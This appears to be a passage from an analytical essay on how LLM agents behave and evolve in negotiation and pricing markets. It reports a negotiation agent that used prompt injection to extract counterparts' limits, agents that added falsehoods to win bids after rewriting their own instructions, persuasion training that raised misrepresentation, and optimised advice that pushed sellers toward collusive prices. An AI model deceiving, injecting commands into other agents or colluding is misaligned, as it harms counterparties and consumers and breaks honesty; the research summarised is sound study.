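The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, in which one agent hides commands in its messages and the other obeys them. It got its counterparts to reveal what they were prepared to offer, and when they offered less, it asked how it was supposed to accept that. Its counterparts rated it in the bottom 4% of agents, which lowered its overall ranking because that counted both value claimed and counterpart ratings. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. If corporate customers look only at the terms they get, this kind of agent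 could do better commercially than it did in the competition.

The agent with the best combined results closed deals in 81% of its negotiations. It was prompted to work through its goals, limits and likely concessions before making an offer, and to keep this analysis secret. It ranked in the top 10% for value claimed and the top 5% for the other side's satisfaction, so an agent can get good terms and still leave its counterpart satisfied.

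In a different experiment, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, had people, LLMs and specially built Bayesian agents bargain in groups. The Bayesian agents ended up with the most surplus, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

### Patience as a setting

A stubborn agent doesn't need to sound tough if it can wait. In a classic model by Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal. If δ is the fraction of a deal's value that a side keeps after one more round, the side that makes the first offer gets a share of

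(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ is its own patience and δ₂ is the other side's. If both are 0.7, the share is 59%. If the first side's owner tells the agent to behave as though its patience were 0.9, and the other side believes this, the share rises to 81%. The exaggeration costs nothing because the two sides agree at once. If both exaggerate, the share is 53%.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this kind of setting with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In 9,840 experiments, a buyer that knew how much demand to expect negotiated with a seller that didn't. Both agents knew from their prompts how patient each side was, so each could see the other's goals, as Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel's main theorem assumes. The stated patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the surplus.

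When the seller's true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average as sellers if the prompt overstated it as 0.9. For buyers, four models did best with the true figure, three with an overstated one and two with an understated one. When the buyer's true patience was 0.9, the highest level tested, five of the nine did better if the prompt understated it. Liang and Xu changed one agent's patience at a time and kept the other at 0.9, so the results don't show what would happen if both owners exaggerated. They also don't show whether patience raises earnings when the other side has to guess it.

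The agents also took an average of 2.98 rounds per negotiation, far more than the 1.25 that the theory predicts. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but the delay used up 21–34% of the possible surplus. Patience therefore wasted surplus in a way that Rubinstein's model leaves out. Too little resistance also caused losses, as the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest models never did.

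Much of an agent's toughness came from its base model. When both sides used the same model, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A vendor that built its agent on Qwen and sold it to both sides would therefore favour buyers without meaning to. Toughness also depended on the agent's role. When the providers' best models negotiated with one another, Google's got 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's got 27% as a seller. A firm that chose an agent for its results as a buyer could therefore get worse results than it expected when using the same agent to sell.

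### Large buyers and small suppliers

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Liang and Xu report that Walmart's agents come from a vendor called Pactum and handle small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Commercial systems like Pactum's give the agent permitted ranges and fallback rules, so the firm's staff largely decide how stubborn it can be. Agents also haggle for consumers in experiments such as those in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), where one LLM acted for the buyer and another for the seller of real products. Liang and Xu cite the paper as a warning about odd behaviour and financial losses.

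Warmth may matter less in supplier deals than it did in the competition. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side is cold or disrespectful. A small supplier that depends on one large retailer is in that position.

The bargaining example shows why stubbornness then loses fewer deals. Suppose the supplier depends so heavily on the retailer that the surplus is always at least 50, and equally likely to be anything from 50 to 100. If the supplier's agent is honest, the retailer's best claim rises from 33.3 to 50, and no deal fails. The retailer expects 62.5 and the supplier 12.5, whereas each would expect 37.5 if both agents were honest. A vendor selling to large buyers could then offer a stubborn agent that looks good on all three earlier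 measures, since it closes every deal and gets better terms than an honest agent.

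## What happens when language-model agents are put through market selection?

Pilgrim and colleagues found that selection can transform a population of LLM agents within 25 rounds, even if no individual agent learns anything. They designed a small market to meet Lewontin's conditions. Each run had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each round, all the agents had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

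Agents started with a balance of 1,000 and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid 1 for every *token* (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of that survivor's prompt.

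The agents and the model that rewrote their prompts had no information about what the market paid for. The agents had no memory and got no feedback, so they couldn't plan or adapt. In a third version, without selection, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and copies of other randomly chosen agents, with rewritten prompts, replaced them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
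|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Towards the end, prompts in the market with fines contained advice such as "Double-check your calculations". One prompt in the market that charged for tokens included the instruction "Silence is mandatory".

The rise from 38% to 67% without selection was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correcting for the number of tests), but with only ten runs, a 29-point rise is hard to dismiss. Claude may tend to make prompts more careful when rewriting them, whatever the market pays for. This would be a *copying bias*, in which copies differ from their originals in a consistent direction, and would belong to the second term of the Price equation.

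Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared the last round of each market with the last round of the version without selection. The market with fines had significantly higher accuracy, and the market that charged for tokens had significantly lower accuracy and token use. Token use was also higher in the market with fines (443 against 383), but that difference could have been due to chance or copying bias.

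The version without selection probably overstates the bias in the market with fines. It replaced two agents a round, while the market with fines replaced only 0.74, so prompts in that market were rewritten fewer times. The market that charged for tokens replaced 1.99 agents a round, so its prompts were rewritten about as often as in the version without selection, but its agents still moved in the opposite direction.

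Selection in that market was also unfinished. An agent breaks even at 100 tokens, so the average agent in the last round, at 160, was still losing 60 a round. Selection had already removed most of the original prompt families. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nobody paid for wrong answers. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so an agent that writes less makes more mistakes. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the experiment. It was 0.78 in the version without selection, so the correlation came from the model and not from the market.

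Biologists call two traits *correlated* when selection on one also changes the other. Suppose four agents use 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens and get 10%, 30%, 60% and 80% of their answers right. If the 400-token agent goes bankrupt and a copy of the 100-token agent replaces it, average token use falls from 250 to 175. Average accuracy also falls, from 45% to 27.5%, even though accuracy played no part in the selection.

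Pilgrim and colleagues expect this to matter most where people can't or don't check an agent's work. Pricing is a difficult case because firms see their profits, but those profits are very noisy. A firm that switches to an agent that does less work on each price sees the saving on its next bill. If the switch lowers its profit by 2%, though, the firm would need 392 store-weeks for each agent to detect the loss at the noise level used earlier. A way of learning could therefore spread because it costs less to run, even if it earns less.

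The experiment has several limits, most of which Pilgrim and colleagues state. They used one model and one task, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the number of agents and the number of rounds in a pilot. The agents did not trade, set prices or communicate, so an agent's earnings depended only on its own answers. Spite and stubbornness could not have raised those earnings, because both work by affecting other agents.

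The agents also had no memory or feedback, so they gave their tenth answer in the same way as their first, and selection could not favour one way of learning over another. The market instead selected for a behaviour, how much working an agent writes out, which passed from agent to agent in the prompt.

### Cooperation over ten generations

In an earlier experiment, agents did respond to one another. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a giving game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents formed pairs, and one member of each pair could give up some of its units. The other received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so generosity could benefit an agent only if later partners considered its reputation. Donors could see what the recipient and some earlier donors in the same chain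 had given, starting with the recipient's choice in the previous round.

The six agents with the most units survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o.

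Even with Claude, cooperation grew in only three of the five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails when initial giving is below some threshold, though five runs are too few to locate it.

The experiment selected among agents, but two other things could have contributed to the result. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Copying bias may therefore explain some of the difference between the models, but the experiment had no version without selection to measure it. The prompt also told every agent that the best-performing half would survive, so agents could account for this when writing their strategies.

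The new agents inherited strategies. One from the first Claude generation started by giving 40% and then gave the average of three recent donations, within limits of 10% and 70%. By the tenth generation, a Claude strategy started by giving 62% and gave less to anyone who had recently given under 24%. These strategies responded to other agents' behaviour, but each agent kept the same one for the whole generation, however badly it worked. McAvoy and colleagues distinguish a strategy from the learning rule that revises it, and by that distinction this experiment selected strategies rather than learning rules.

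### Tuning one model to win

Other experiments improve a single agent, so no agent becomes more common at another's expense. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. They then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

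The gains were modest. After training by the second method, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's about 56% of the time. Human readers also preferred the trained model's pitch, in 520 of 925 comparisons. In one pitch, the trained model wrote that a protective case for a Garmin watch was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

El and Zou report that such misrepresentation rose by 14%, from 2.28% of Llama's pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in every 1,024. Three separate checks of the untrained model's pitches gave figures between 1.76% and 2.54%, so a rise of this size could easily be noise. In social media posts, Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

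El and Zou repeated the training with a different simulated audience, described by facts such as age and income instead of by biography. On average, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections rose again. Election disinformation did not rise, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour became slightly rarer. Training models to win an audience therefore seems to increase some bad behaviours as correlated traits, but which ones depends on the model and the audience.

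El and Zou's training involved selection, since one of two messages was kept after each comparison. But they compared the trained models only with untrained ones. To measure how much of the change came from the audience's choices, they also needed a model trained on messages picked at random, the equivalent of Pilgrim and colleagues' market without selection.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

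An agent can also do the tuning itself. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each scenario described what a client wanted and gave two bidders private information about their own abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' claims, and an auditor, who compared those claims with the private information. After bidding, an agent reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions.

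When the instructions did not mention deception, the six models tested won 2–10% of bids before the rewrite and 20–48% afterwards. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose much less, from 84–94% to 90–98%, because nearly all sessions already contained one. Falsehoods also appeared in more of the agents' messages, with GPT-5's share rising from 64% to 78%. But the agents could have become more persuasive in other ways, so it is unclear from the win rates whether the added falsehoods explain the gains.

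When Ying and colleagues told agents to look for honest strategies, the agents put falsehoods in fewer of their messages. Yet the auditor counted 5.3–5.4 false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi with this guidance, compared with about 3.7 from agents without it. When Ying and colleagues tested rewritten instructions in nine new scenarios, Qwen won every bid with the deceptive version and 67% of bids with the honest one.

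They conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once, and no instructions spread from one agent to another. Testing it would mean filling a market with deceptive bidders, adding a few honest ones, and seeing whether firms came to copy the honest ones. The results might also differ if clients discovered false claims after the work was done, which never happened in this experiment.

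The guidance for the rewrite is part of a learning disposition because it sets the goal an agent changes towards. Ying and colleagues compared guidance towards deception, guidance towards honesty and no particular guidance. They assigned these conditions themselves, so the experiment shows how agents performed under each one, but not which one firms would end up copying.

### A prompt that teaches agents how to learn

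One pricing experiment changed the agents' learning rules more directly. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had two GPT-5.2 agents sell competing products for 30 periods. Each could see its own results and its rival's prices. Both agents also received the same page of advice, which was blank at first. After they played in four different markets, another LLM read the records and improved the advice. That LLM could not mention particular prices or use the page to pass on secrets. Tian repeated this three times.

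The agents priced above the Nash level before receiving advice. With advice, their total profit stayed about the same, but their prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to what it would earn under monopoly pricing (p = 0.03 for the third round of advice compared with none). Similar behaviour appeared in four markets not used in the optimisation.

Much of the final advice is about how to react to results. Agents should wait for a second result before deciding that a price has stopped working. They should stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results and return to the best price they have confirmed. An earlier version included advice to raise prices gradually when a competitor raised its own. These rules are learning dispositions written in plain English because they specify how fast to change and on what evidence.

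The optimiser may have learned such rules in training, because textbooks and websites contain plenty of pricing advice. A useful check would have been to give it records from unrelated markets as well and see whether it wrote much the same page.

Both sellers also always received the same advice, and the optimiser was set to raise total profit. The market never included a seller with different advice, such as advice to undercut its rival once prices had settled. Tian's procedure resembles the earlier case of the vendor that compares whole markets in which every seller is a client, and so pushes prices towards the monopoly level.

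### How an LLM pricing agent revises its prices

The best measurement of a learning disposition comes from a study with no selection or tuning. Bichler and colleagues tested how well their short algorithm, described earlier, imitates an LLM seller. Every 25 periods, the seller revises its probabilities for different prices based on a summary of its past profits.

They estimated the algorithm's settings from some runs and tested it on others. In all seven kinds of market they tried, when the seller changed its average price noticeably, the algorithm predicted the new probabilities better than assuming that nothing would change. They then put the algorithm in the seller's place. In a market with a price ceiling of 0.36, its final prices were off by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternatives they tried.

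One setting is inertia, the weight the seller gives to its previous plan. Settings like this describe how the seller learns, whatever price it charges. Without inertia, the algorithm undercut rival learners in 81% of late periods, while the LLM seller did so in 59%.

The LLM seller also earned more than four standard learning algorithms, taking 71–72% of the combined profit against each over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. At one price an hour, 2,000 periods last 83 days, so a firm that reviewed its agents every quarter would keep the LLM seller. Standard algorithms that learn only from their own profits needed at least 100,000 periods to settle, or more than 11 years at that rate.

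Rivals with better information were harder to beat. An LLM seller that saw the full price history earned only 29% of the combined profit against an algorithm that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. Many of the study's results, including those from markets that mix different kinds of LLM seller, each come from a single run.

Bichler and colleagues also changed one feature of the sellers at a time to find out why some kept prices high. Asking the sellers for a set of probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the Nash level.

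This matters for selection on costs. Asking an LLM for a new price every period is expensive, so a vendor of cheap products might ask it only every 25 or 50 periods and give it a summary. The vendor would do this to save money, but its customers would get an agent that learns differently. Cost and learning would then be correlated traits because the vendor bundled them, whereas in the arithmetic market the link came from the model.

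| Study | What changed the agents | Control for copying bias | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Selection among agents | Yes | Behaviour: the length and accuracy of answers |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Selection among agents, with advice from survivors | No | Strategy: how much to give, and to whom |
| El and Zou | Optimisation of one model | No | Behaviour: winning messages and false claims |
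| Ying and colleagues | Optimisation of an agent by itself | No | Behaviour: winning bids and false claims |
| Tian | Optimisation of one prompt for both sellers | No | Prices and profits, under advice that contains learning rules |
| Bichler and colleagues | Nothing | Not needed | Learning disposition: how a seller updates its prices |

### What a direct test would look like

None of the six studies shows a market selecting for a way of learning, but together they provide most of what a test would need. An experimenter could fill many copies of the two-seller market with LLM agents that run on the same model and differ only in their instructions for learning. Some would move straight to the price they think best, and others would move only halfway to it. All the agents would see and remember their results, unlike those in the arithmetic market.

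After a few rounds, the experimenter would retire some agents and give the learning instructions of others to new agents. The new agents should not receive their parents' notes or latest prices. Otherwise, an agent could do well because it inherited a good price, and the experimenter would wrongly credit its way of learning.

The experimenter would also have to measure learning separately from prices, since fast and slow learners both end up near 33.3. Before and after selection, each agent could start at a price of 50 and face the same scripted rival, which always charges 33.3. The agent's best price is then also 33.3, so an agent that moves to 41.7 in the first round has closed half the gap, and one that moves to 33.3 has closed all of it. Biologists similarly grow plants from different places in one garden to see which differences are inherited.

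Suppose both sellers start at a price of 20 and firms compare agents after three rounds. The earlier example implies that selection should favor slow agents if firms copy the higher earner in their own market, and fast agents if they copy the type with the higher average earnings across many markets. A third version, with random replacement, would show whether rewriting alone makes agents slower or faster.

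With 40 agents, 25 reviews and ten runs of each version, the test would need 90,000 decisions from the LLM, six times as many as Pilgrim and colleagues collected. If firms waited 50 rounds between reviews, as some real ones might, it would need 1.5 million. An experimenter could avoid most of that computation by replacing the LLM with an algorithm like the one Bichler and colleagues fitted and letting settings such as inertia vary from agent to agent. But that algorithm imitates only one kind of LLM seller and does not explain the sellers that kept prices high.
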